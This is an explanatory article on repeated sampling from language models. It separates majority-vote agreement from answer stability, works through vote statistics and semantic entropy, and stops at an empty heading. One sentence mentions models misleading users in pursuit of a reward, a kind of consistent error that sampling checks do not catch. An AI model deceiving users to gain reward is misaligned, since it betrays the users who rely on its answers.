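# Stable answers and agreed answers in repeated sampling from language models

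## Asking a language model the same question again

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, and it can give different answers when asked the same question again. Researchers and developers ask a model one question many times and use how often each answer appears to judge how far to trust the result. They also check whether an answer stays the same when they ask the question in a different way. People often call both "consistency", but they are separate measurements, and an answer can score well on one and badly on the other.

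A club has four women and five men. How many committees of three include at least one woman? The answer is 74, because there are 84 possible committees and 10 are all male. If someone put this school combinatorics question to a model ten times, each time in a fresh conversation, six replies might end in 74. Three might end in 112, from picking one woman first and then any two of the other eight people, which counts some committees more than once. One might end in 80, from subtracting the four all-female committees instead of the ten all-male ones.

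Each reply, together with its written reasoning, is a sample. The agreement share is the fraction of samples that give the most frequent answer, here 60%. A majority vote returns that answer, 74. The same person can then ask again in four ways:

- Rerun the whole vote. Draw ten fresh samples and count again; the vote is stable if 74 wins a second time. If every sample has a 60% chance of ending in 74, a 30% chance of 112 and a 10% chance of 80, then 112 beats 74 in about one new batch in nine.
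- Let the model reason further. Interrupt the reasoning partway with a probe, a short prompt that makes the model state its current answer, and then let it carry on. The answer is stable if the later reasoning ends at the same number.
- Tell the model to reconsider. Show it the earlier answer and ask for another, without any new information.
- Change the wording or the context. Turn the committee into a jury, or put a remark in front of the question from somebody who thinks the answer is 112. In multi-agent debate the added context is what other models, or other copies of the same model, have answered.

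The word "stability" means little unless the writer says what was repeated or changed. The tests also differ in that a rerun checks the most common answer in ten samples, while the other three usually check a single answer.

### Why the answers differ

Language models produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then converts the scores to probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. This weighted draw is called sampling.

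A setting called temperature controls how evenly probability is spread across the possible tokens. The software divides each score by the temperature T before converting the scores to probabilities, so a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). Three tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at T = 1 would have 78%, 20% and 2% at T = 0.5, and 47%, 33% and 19% at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%.

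An unusual token matters mostly through its effect on later tokens, since each draw depends on the text so far. Models commonly write out their intermediate steps (a chain of reasoning) before they answer, and in the committee question the samples diverge early in those steps. Starting by counting all the committees leads toward 74, while starting by choosing a woman leads toward 112.

Answers can still vary at temperature 0. That setting should remove the variation, "at least theoretically" (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025), because the draw then always picks the most likely token. In a September 2025 post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. At the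 next token, 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

The texts differed because of how servers process requests. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which changes with traffic, affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can change the last digits of a score, which sometimes gives a different token the highest score. After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were identical. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) calls the randomness used for sampling "intentional randomness" and the randomness added by the computing system "implementation randomness".

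Users of many recent commercial models cannot choose the temperature. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 return an error if a request sets it to anything other than the default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature only when its reasoning effort, the setting for how much it reasons before it answers, is "none". Anyone who samples these models repeatedly with reasoning switched on must therefore use the amount of randomness the company has chosen.

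### What the vote does

A majority vote picks the most common answer, even if fewer than half the samples gave it. If ten samples split 4, 3, 2 and 1, the answer with four wins. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) popularized this procedure under the name self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They drew 40 samples per question at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 and counted only the final answers, not the reasoning.

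Choosing the most common answer requires a rule for ties. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family and found ties for first place in 7.5% of 50-sample runs on a mathematics contest and in 0.8% on a multiple-choice science test. They broke ties by choosing the lowest-numbered answer, and choosing at random among the tied answers instead hardly changed their results.

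When the samples already match, the vote changes nothing. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the American law-school admission test. GPT-5 gave the same answer in all five samples on 97.4% of 77 questions, and the vote scored 97.4%, the same as the first sample alone.

### How much the way of asking matters

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, compared several ways of asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the same 198 hard science questions again. They ran the model at temperature 0. They first asked each question in three identical, separate calls, and two answers to the same question differed 22.4% of the time. Then they showed the model one of its own answers, without the reasoning behind it. The model changed 8.8% of its answers when the instruction ended "Please answer this question again based on the above information", and 16.7%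 when the instruction used "reconsider" in place of "answer again".

So the answers changed least when the model could see its earlier answer and had a neutral instruction, and most when it started afresh. A study that reports only one of these figures as the model's stability gives readers a poor idea of the other two.

Models can be much less consistent when the wording changes than when the same call is repeated. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) tested three small open models, each of which repeated its answer across three identical calls on more than 99% of questions. The experimenters then gave feedback on the answers, phrasing the same message in three ways. When the feedback suggested the correct answer, Gemma3-4B reacted the same way to all three phrasings on only 7.8% of questions, and Qwen3-4B on 59.8%. SmolLM3-3B did so on 100%, but its stability came from compliance, since it adopted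 whatever answer the feedback suggested, right or wrong.

Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, tested the effect of changing the context, using number sequences with more than one valid continuation. Under the rules they allowed, 7, 11, 15 can continue with 19 or 15. They asked a model for the next number, asked it in a separate conversation for the rule, and checked whether the rule produced the number. GPT-4's rule did so 82% of the time on average, compared with about 15% for random picks among valid answers. They call this match "self-consistency" too, though it involves no vote.

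### Correct, calibrated and honest

An answer that is frequent or steady might be good in three separate respects.

Correctness is the simplest. The answer is right or it is wrong, and on a test with an answer key anyone can check.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The confidence can be a number in the model's output or one measured from outside, such as the agreement share. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of its answers with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single answer can't show whether a model is well calibrated.

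Honesty means saying what one believes. Applying the word to a language model assumes that the model has something like beliefs, and Bartsch and colleagues note that this assumption has come under scrutiny.

An answer can easily be honest, correct or well calibrated without being all three. A student who makes the double-counting mistake, arrives at 112 and writes down 112 is honest but wrong. If the student instead copies 74 from a neighbour, against his own calculation, the answer is correct but not honest. Suppose a model answers 74 and says it is 50% sure, as it does on every question of this type, but it gets 95% of them right. Its answer is correct, but its confidence is too low, which is a calibration failure just as overconfidence is.

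### Measures and test sets

Four measures come up repeatedly in the experiments.

- Percentage points are the plain difference between two percentages. A rise from 40% to 50% is ten percentage points, although it is a 25% increase.
- Rank correlation (usually Spearman's) compares two orderings, for example questions in order of agreement share and in order of how often the model gets them right. It is 1 when the orders match, 0 when they have no tendency to rise or fall together, and −1 when one reverses the other.
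- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives 1, and 0.5 is chance.
- Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps by group size. Suppose 60 answers have 90% confidence and 45 of them (75%) are right, while another 40 have 60% confidence and 24 of them (60%) are right. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09.

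AUROC and rank correlation depend only on how confidence scores rank the answers. If a model halved every confidence it stated, neither would change, but the calibration error could change a lot. A score can therefore be good for deciding which answers to check first even if it is useless as a probability.

The test sets recur as well:

- GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.
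- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of competition mathematics.
- MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, most of them with ten options.

The answer format affects the agreement share regardless of the model's ability. Ding (2026) points out in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so the share can't fall much below a quarter even if the model guesses at random. On AIME, random guesses would spread over a thousand possible answers. A share of 40% is therefore a weak result on GPQA-Diamond but rather striking on AIME.

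### Three readings of a repeated answer

People who work with repeated samples disagree about what repeated answers show. Some take agreement as evidence that an answer is true. Wang and colleagues support this view by appealing to the ordinary experience that a person who reaches the same result by several different routes has more reason to trust it.

Another view emphasizes stability. A model's answer may change when the model reasons for longer, is asked to reconsider, or is given the question in new words. On this view, an answer that stays the same under these conditions deserves some trust that a count of matching answers alone would not justify.

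On a sceptical reading, both measurements show only how concentrated the model's answers are. The answers may cluster on the truth, but they may also cluster for other reasons. Ding gives the examples of a memorised rule of thumb, a shared misconception and a preference for options in a certain position.

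## How agreement and stability come apart

Suppose someone puts the committee question to a model twice, in two fresh conversations. Both replies end in 74 with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, both in 112 with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and both in 80 with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The replies therefore match 46% of the time. In general, if the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, two independent samples match with probability

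p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

The agreement share also summarizes these probabilities. As the number of samples grows, it approaches the probability of the most likely answer (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*), which is 60% in the committee question. The matching probability always lies between the square of that probability and the probability itself, here between 36% and 60%, so the two measures tend to rise and fall together. Zhang and colleagues computed both for 50-sample runs of the GPT-4.1 models and used each to predict whether the most common answer was correct. The AUROC was 0.770 for the agreement share and 0.769 for the matching probability.

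If "stable" means that one fresh sample gives the same answer as another, then stability and agreement are the same quantity, the matching probability. They differ when stability means that repeated votes produce the same winner, or when the repetitions are not independent.

### Rerunning a vote

The winner of a vote is also random. If the answers win with probabilities w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, two votes have the same winner with probability w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …, which is the earlier formula applied to votes instead of samples. An answer's chance of winning can be very different from its chance of appearing in one sample. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that an answer that appears in only 20% of the samples still wins if the other 80% all differ from one another.

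Take two questions, each with 50 samples per vote and ties broken at random:

- Case A has one answer at 40% and ten others at 6% each.
- Case B has two answers, at 52% and 48%.

Two samples match about 20% of the time in case A (0.16 + 10 × 0.0036 = 0.196) and about 50% of the time in case B (0.2704 + 0.2304 = 0.5008). But the vote is more stable in case A, where the winner almost never changes on a rerun. In case B, two reruns produce the same winner only about 52% of the time.

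The gap between the two most likely answers explains this. Call the gap g, so that g = p₁ − p₂.

1. Keep a running count of the top answer's lead over one rival. Each sample adds one to the lead with probability p₁, takes one away with probability p₂, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.
2. After n samples the lead averages n × g.
3. The lead varies from one vote to the next, with a standard deviation of √n × √(p₁ + p₂ − g²).
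4. Dividing the average lead by its standard deviation gives g√n / √(p₁ + p₂ − g²). The normal curve turns this number into an approximate chance that the top answer beats the rival.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Two samples match | 19.6% | 50.1% |
| Gap between the top two answers | 34 points | 4 points |
| Average lead after 50 samples | 17 votes | 2 votes |
| Standard deviation of the lead | 4.1 votes | 7.1 votes |
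| Average lead in standard deviations | 4.1 | 0.28 |
| Top answer wins the vote | 99.97% | 61% |
| Two votes name the same winner | 99.94% | 52% |

The last row follows from the one above it. In case B, 0.61² + 0.39² is about 0.52.

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) proved in *PETS* that the normal curve is a good approximation when n is large. Their "self-consistency rate" is the chance that a vote returns the answer that an unlimited number of samples would favour. They also proved that with two possible answers and random tie-breaking, a vote with an even number of samples finds the top answer exactly as often as a vote with one sample fewer. The fiftieth sample in case B therefore makes the vote no more likely to find the top answer.

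The normal curve is less accurate for very rare events, so the case A figures come from the exact probabilities for one rival. Each of the ten rivals has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of winning, so another answer wins about 3 votes in 10,000. An exact calculation would add up all of the roughly 75 billion ways 50 samples can split among eleven answers. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives the exact sum, notes that it cannot be computed for large votes, and uses an upper bound instead. Li and Long (2026) apply a tighter bound to votes of this kind in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*. For case A, that bound guarantees that the top answer fails to win in less than 0.3% of votes.

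Ranking the two cases by agreement share alone would wrongly make case B look more stable. The winner has about 40% of the samples in case A and about 56% in case B. The case B figure is above 52% because the winner is whichever answer gets more votes, so any votes it gained by chance also raise its share. The number of votes for second place is much more useful for judging whether a rerun would give the same winner.

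### How many samples a close vote needs

The top answer's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of samples, n, but the lead's standard deviation grows only with √n. If the gap between the top two answers' probabilities is halved, a vote therefore needs about four times as many samples to be equally stable. In case B, each vote would need about 3,400 samples for the top answer to win 99% of votes.

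*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that a number of samples proportional to 1/g² is enough for a reliable vote, and that with fewer, the vote still fails on some questions with substantial probability. The proof uses a difficult question of the same form as case B, with two answers that have probabilities (1 + g)/2 and (1 − g)/2, but with a far smaller gap.

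The formula depends on p₁ + p₂ as well as the gap. Suppose the top two answers have 10% and 6%, and the rest of the probability is spread thinly over many others. The gap is four points, as in case B, but the top answer beats its closest rival in about 76% of votes, compared with 61% in case B. Fewer samples go to either answer, so the lead varies less. Li and Long make the same point about their bounds, noting that the gap alone understates how quickly a vote settles when the probability is spread over many answers.

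In practice nobody knows the probabilities beforehand. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, designed a rule for deciding when to stop sampling. The user names an answer in advance and draws samples until two conditions hold:

- The answer leads the runner-up by more than chance could plausibly explain.
- Its probability is safely above that of any answer that has not appeared yet.

The second condition matters because an answer with a 10% probability has a 12% chance of not appearing in the first 20 samples. The rule limits the risk of certifying an answer that is not the model's most likely one, however often the user checks the results during sampling. The expected number of samples again grows roughly as 1/g².

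Questions with a clear leading answer need far fewer samples than questions with a close vote, so giving every question the same number wastes samples. Liu and colleagues moved samples from the first group to the second. On GPQA, their method matched the full-sized vote on every question with up to 75% fewer samples than an equal split needed, provided all the questions were available at the start.

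### The correct answer is not in the formulas

The probabilities describe what the model produces, so the calculations are the same whichever answer is correct. If the 40% answer in case A is wrong and the correct one has a probability of 6%, the vote returns the wrong answer 99.97% of the time, and a rerun will almost certainly return it again.

Li and Long state that when the correct answer is the most likely one, the chance that the vote misses it shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows. The chance that the vote finds the correct answer shrinks exponentially if a wrong answer is the most likely one. More samples make the winner more stable in both cases, but more accurate only in the first. Ota and colleagues likewise describe their guarantee as "distinct from answer correctness".

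The second situation is common on hard questions. Li and Long drew nine samples for each problem in MATH-500. A wrong answer got more votes than the correct one on 28.4% of problems with GPT-4.1 mini and 27.2% with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

### How often winners change in practice

In *Route-Verify-Vote*, Xiao (2026) drew 16 samples for each of 1,000 reasoning questions from an open model in the Qwen family, using the same prompts and settings throughout. Each question had four options, any number of which could be correct, and two answers counted as the same only if they selected exactly the same options. On average, two single runs through the 1,000 questions gave different answers to 214 of them. All 16 samples agreed on 457 questions, and on 90 the most common answer led by two votes or fewer.

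Xiao then added 16 more samples to the 201 questions where the lead was at most six. The winner changed on 33 of them, and 29 of those changes were among the questions with a lead of two or less. Roughly a third of the closest votes changed, compared with only about one in 28 of the others, which fits the mathematics well. A fresh vote would probably have changed more winners, because the enlarged vote still included the original 16 samples.

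Zhang and colleagues found much less stability. They compared pairs of 50-sample batches from GPT-4.1 mini on the same question and found that the winning answer differed in 40% of 178 pairs on GPQA-Diamond and 82% of 175 pairs on AIME. They also sorted the pairs by the agreement share in one of the two batches.

| Test | Agreement share in one batch | Pairs with different winners |
|---|---|---|
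| GPQA-Diamond | 28% to under 72% | 64% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 72% to under 98% | 44% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 98% or more | 17% |
| AIME | 6% to under 28% | 91% |
| AIME | 28% to under 84% | 79% |
| AIME | 84% or more | 78% |

These pairs are not exact reruns. Ding collected the samples from 53 people on a graduate computer science course, who each wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact model version. The two batches in every pair also came from different parts of the experiment, one of which had noticeably lower accuracy on AIME. When Zhang and colleagues left that part out, the rates were 41% on GPQA-Diamond and 80% on AIME, so that part was not the main cause.

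The 17% figure is far too high for sampling alone to explain. Even if the top answer in a batch where at least 49 of 50 samples agree had a true probability of only 80%, and a single rival had the other 20%, a fresh batch under identical conditions would produce a different winner only about once in a million times. Nearly all the changes in that group must therefore come from differences in the prompts or in other conditions. The same reasoning applies to the 78% on AIME. These rates are better evidence of how often the winner changes when the prompt changes than of how often it changes on a rerun.

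Agreement can be high within each batch of samples but low between batches. If the answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on under one prompt and q₁, q₂ and so on under another, two samples, one from each prompt, match with probability p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … Suppose the model picks option B 99% of the time and option C 1% of the time under the first prompt, and the reverse under the second. Two samples then match about 98% of the time if they share a prompt and about 2% of the time if they do not.

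Ding tested one such change by shuffling the answer options. For each of 48 GPQA-Diamond questions, he drew 50 samples with the original order and 50 with each of two random orders. The most common answer, judged by its content and not its letter, stayed the same across the different orders on only 35% of questions with GPT-4.1 mini and 56% with GPT-4.1.

### When repetitions are not independent

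The formulas for reruns require that all samples come from the same probabilities and that no sample affects another. Fresh conversations with a fixed prompt and fixed settings nearly meet these conditions. Liu and colleagues add that the software must not reuse a random seed, the number that determines its random draws. With a fixed seed, 50 requests could return 50 copies of one text, which would give an agreement share of 100% even though the model had in effect been sampled only once.

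Independence here means only that one draw does not affect the next. All 50 samples still come from one model with one set of training data, so they can easily share a mistake. Zhang and colleagues sampled five open models under one fixed procedure and found that independent draws from each question's own mix of answers reproduced almost all the agreement among wrong answers.

Repetitions can lose their independence in several ways:

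- **A shared context.** A model that can see its earlier answer may simply copy it. If it copies 90% of the time and otherwise answers afresh, two answers in case A match with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.196, or about 92%, instead of 20%. This may be why GPT-4o changed fewer answers in the tests by Hao and colleagues when it could see its earlier one.
- **A shared start to the reasoning.** On the committee question, ten continuations of a chain that starts by choosing a woman may all end in 112, but they show only what usually follows that opening. Repeated probes of one chain have the same weakness, since each probe reads everything that the earlier probes read, as Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, point out.
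- **Messages from peers.** Samanta and colleagues measure agreement after a multi-agent debate with the same fraction that they use for independent samples. They define the two as separate quantities, and rightly so, because a copy of the model that adopts its neighbour's answer raises the fraction without working through the question separately.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how quickly dependence between samples reduces the precision gained from extra ones. Each sample is marked 1 if it gives the top answer and 0 if it does not. If any two marks have correlation r, then n samples estimate that answer's probability only as precisely as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent samples would. For 50 samples, that is about 8.5 independent samples when r is 0.1 and only one when r is 1.

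A copy that changes its answer in a debate may have read a good argument, so its dependence on other copies doesn't make the answer wrong. But the extra matching answers can't be counted as separate attempts.

### Four combinations

With 50 independent samples and unchanged conditions, very high agreement practically guarantees that a rerun will have the same most common answer. High agreement can occur with an unstable answer only if the repetitions depend on one another or something changes between them. When agreement is low, the answer may be stable or unstable, depending on how far the most common answer leads the second most common. In the table, "high" means that at least 90% of the answers match, and "low" means that fewer than 60% do.

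| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | On two GPQA-Diamond questions in Ding's data, every person's samples unanimously gave option C, despite different prompts. The correct option was B. | In an example from Mo and colleagues, ten probes in a row of one chain of reasoning gave 37. With further reasoning the answer changed to 46, which was correct. |
| **Low agreement** | Case A: the top answer has only 40% of the probability, but two votes of 50 samples name the same winner 99.94% of the time. | Case B: the winner has about 56% of the samples on average, and two votes of 50 name the same winner only 52% of the time. |

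## The case for trusting answers that many samples share

Voting picks the most common answer, whether it is right or wrong. People who trust agreement also claim that a model reaches the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Wang and colleagues hypothesized this when they popularized self-consistency. They suggested that correct chains of reasoning "tend to have greater agreement in their final answer than incorrect processes".

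### Sample, extract, vote

Wang and colleagues sampled chains of reasoning by giving the model a few worked examples and then the question. Their software extracted the answers with a simple rule, which in the arithmetic tests took the first number after the words "The answer is". A majority vote over those numbers gave the result.

One of the questions was about Henry, who stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The task was to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, Google's PaLM-540B left out the second stop and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

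Wang and colleagues compared a single greedy chain with a vote over 40 samples. These are some of their scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems:

| Model | One greedy chain | Vote over 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

The gains were often smaller on commonsense questions. PaLM-540B, for example, went from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA. All these figures are now dated, and a vote can add little for a newer model whose samples nearly always match, as GPT-5's did on the law-school test.

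Two comparisons suggest that the gain came from varied reasoning and not just from running the model more often. Putting LaMDA-137B's worked examples in 40 different orders, decoding greedily each time and taking a vote raised the score only from 17.1% to 19.2%. Weighting PaLM-540B's votes by each chain's length-adjusted probability scored 74.1%, about the same as a plain count, because the model gave right and wrong chains similar probabilities. Counting answers therefore separated right from wrong much better than the probability of any one chain could.

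They also found that the agreement share on GSM8K was highly correlated with accuracy, and proposed using low agreement as a warning that the model is unsure. The correlation means that answers with higher agreement tend to be correct more often, but the agreement share may not equal the probability that an answer is correct.

### Many ways to be wrong

The committee question has one right answer, but different mistakes lead to different wrong answers, such as 112 and 80. When wrong answers are spread out like this, the right one can still be the most common, even if most samples are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes this argument using a model that is right only 30% of the time.

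Suppose a model gives the right answer in 30% of samples and splits the other 70% evenly among ten wrong answers, at 7% each. The right answer is then more than four times as likely as any wrong answer. A vote over five samples is right about 46% of the time (with ties broken at random), and a vote over 40 samples about 97% of the time.

With the same numbers, a match between two independent samples would be evidence that their answer is right. Both samples are right with probability 0.3² = 0.09, and they give the same wrong answer with probability 10 × 0.07² = 0.049. If they match, the chance that they are right is therefore 0.09 / 0.139, or about 65%, more than double the 30% chance for one sample.

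All of this assumes that errors scatter. Suppose instead that half of the wrong samples make the same mistake, so that one wrong answer has 35% and five others have 7% each. The model is still right 30% of the time, but matching samples now mean something quite different:

| Samples drawn, all matching | Chance they are right if errors scatter | Chance they are right if half the errors coincide |
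|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 65% | 38% |
| 3 | 89% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 35% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 18% |

In the last column, a long run of matching answers is evidence against the answer. We can't tell which column applies from the matching answers alone, and we need experiments to measure how often models repeat the same wrong answer.

More votes help only on questions where the model gives the right answer more often than any other, though the *Hitchhiker's Guide* also lists steadily rising accuracy as a property of voting with more samples. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites work in which accuracy over a whole test rose and then fell as votes were added, which can happen when a test mixes easy and hard questions.

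A small vote can fail even when errors are scattered. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a five-sample vote with a greedy answer on 200 problems from each of two mathematics sets. They tested two very small models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, each in a standard and a compressed version. Voting raised accuracy by 1.5 to 7 percentage points in seven of the eight comparisons and lowered it by 3 points in the other.

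Those net figures include losses, because the vote replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of problems. In 80% to 90% of these cases, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. The standard Qwen model gave an average of 3.8 different answers in five samples, so two chance appearances were often enough for a wrong answer to win. More samples would help in such cases if the right answer was the model's most likely one, but Yang and colleagues drew only five and so could not test this.

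### Agreement between sentences

A vote needs answers that software can match, such as numbers or option letters. If a model answers in sentences, "Paris" and "It's Paris" look like two answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed grouping answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the method further and published it in *Nature*. It works as follows:

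1. Sample several answers to the question. Both papers used ten.
2. Group the answers by two-way entailment. The first answer starts a group. Software compares each later answer with one member of every existing group, and a language model judges whether each of the two implies the other, given the question. If both implications hold, the answer joins that group. If it fits no group, it starts a new one.
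3. Compute the entropy over the groups. If the groups hold fractions p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on of the samples, the semantic entropy is −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + …).

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one by meaning. Their entropy is (0.7 × 0.357) + (0.2 × 1.609) + (0.1 × 2.303), or about 0.80 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if each had a different one.

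Semantic entropy is closely related to the agreement share, but it also depends on how the minority answers are spread. Ten answers split into groups of seven, one, one and one have the same 70% agreement share as ten split into groups of seven, two and one, but their entropy is higher, at 0.94.

Counting samples like this is the "discrete" version of the method. The standard version weights each answer by the probability the model gave its tokens, but some companies do not reveal these probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly.

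Entailment has to hold in both directions because a more specific answer implies a vaguer one. "On 1 October 1998" implies "in 1998", but not the reverse. Requiring both directions can split answers that a person would accept as the same. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave the full date and others only the year, so the method wrongly flagged a correct answer. Such grouping errors were fairly rare in earlier work by Kuhn and colleagues, who labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that the software's judgements were right for 92.7% on one test set and 95.5% on another.

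According to *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026), some researchers have since replaced the method's all-or-nothing groups with degrees of similarity, and others estimate the entropy from the model's internal activity to avoid the computation that sampling requires.

### How well semantic entropy finds mistakes

Kuhn and colleagues tested models with up to 30 billion parameters from OPT, a 2022 family of open models. On TriviaQA, the ten samples had 3.89 different meanings on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers from a supporting passage.

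In the broader *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 400 test questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and elementary mathematics. They removed any supporting passages, because with them the models made too few mistakes to study. For each question they drew ten samples at temperature 1 to measure the entropy, and one more at temperature 0.1 as the model's actual answer. GPT-4 judged whether that answer matched the reference answer.

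They compared semantic entropy with three other ways of predicting mistakes. These are the average AUROCs over the 30 combinations of model and question set:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, after showing it the sampled answers | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.687 |

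Grouping by meaning therefore raised the AUROC by about 0.10. The score ranged only from 0.78 to 0.81 across model families. But at an AUROC of 0.79, many mistakes still go undetected.

Longer texts need an extra step, since two biographies of the same person can differ only because they mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote questions that the claim would answer, then generated new answers to them, and the researchers averaged the entropy of those answers. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

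### Arbitrary errors and consistent ones

Farquhar and colleagues limit their claims about the method to confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that irrelevant details such as the random seed can change them. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might sometimes correctly name the protein KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly name KRAS G12D.

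The definition of confabulation in Farquhar and colleagues' paper excludes errors that a model learned from false training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and cases where a model misleads the user in pursuit of a reward. All of these can produce the same wrong answer every time. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar said in a University of Oxford news release (2024). OATML, the Oxford research group behind the paper, describes asking again with a different seed as a "key test" for confabulation in its blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

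Semantic entropy, then, detects instability between fresh samples. Inferring error from high entropy is much safer than inferring truth from low entropy. If ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, and the groups contradict one another, at most seven of the ten can be right. High entropy therefore guarantees that many samples are wrong, unless the software has separated compatible answers, as it did with the BSkyB dates. When all ten answers are in one group, they could all be right or all be wrong.

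The AUROCs show that the inference often works anyway. Farquhar and colleagues scored the method against every wrong answer, including the consistent ones it was never meant to catch, and concluded that arbitrary errors were a large part of these models' mistakes. That conclusion is reasonable for the models they tested, but it may not hold for a newer model that makes fewer arbitrary errors, because consistent errors could be a larger share of its mistakes.

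Other writers often leave out the limits. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a medical review, describes answers with low semantic entropy as "more trustworthy" and the method as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". Such a gate would let through any medical misconception the model had learned thoroughly.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) states the general intuition that factually correct content stays the same across samples and invented content varies. Its results support this only weakly. On 600 answers from four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters), agreement between five samples had an AUROC of 0.638, and semantic entropy tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Models this small are a hard case, but the results are a good reason to test the method on a given model before relying on it.

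### Deciding how many samples to draw

Developers in 2025 and 2026 use agreement mainly to decide where to use computation. The simplest way to save computation is to stop sampling once one answer is clearly ahead. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) uses a popular stopping rule from 2023 that depends only on v₁ and v₂, the counts for the two leading answers. The rule assumes that every possible split between the two is equally likely beforehand, and computes the probability that the leader would stay ahead with unlimited samples. This probability is the share of a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution that lies above one half.

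After three matching answers and no others, the probability is 93.75%. After four it is 96.9%, so a user who wants 95% can stop there. If one early answer differs, the leading answer needs six votes to reach 95%. The rule can save many samples on questions where the model nearly always gives the same answer, but it also stops after four samples when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

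Yang and colleagues propose deciding first whether to take a vote. Their software checks signals such as how far the most likely token led the others at each step of the greedy answer, and takes a vote only when the model seems unsure. With their small models, it skipped 45% to 99% of votes and kept about 98% of the accuracy of always voting, though the uncertainty around the 98% figure is wide.

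### Passing a question to a stronger model

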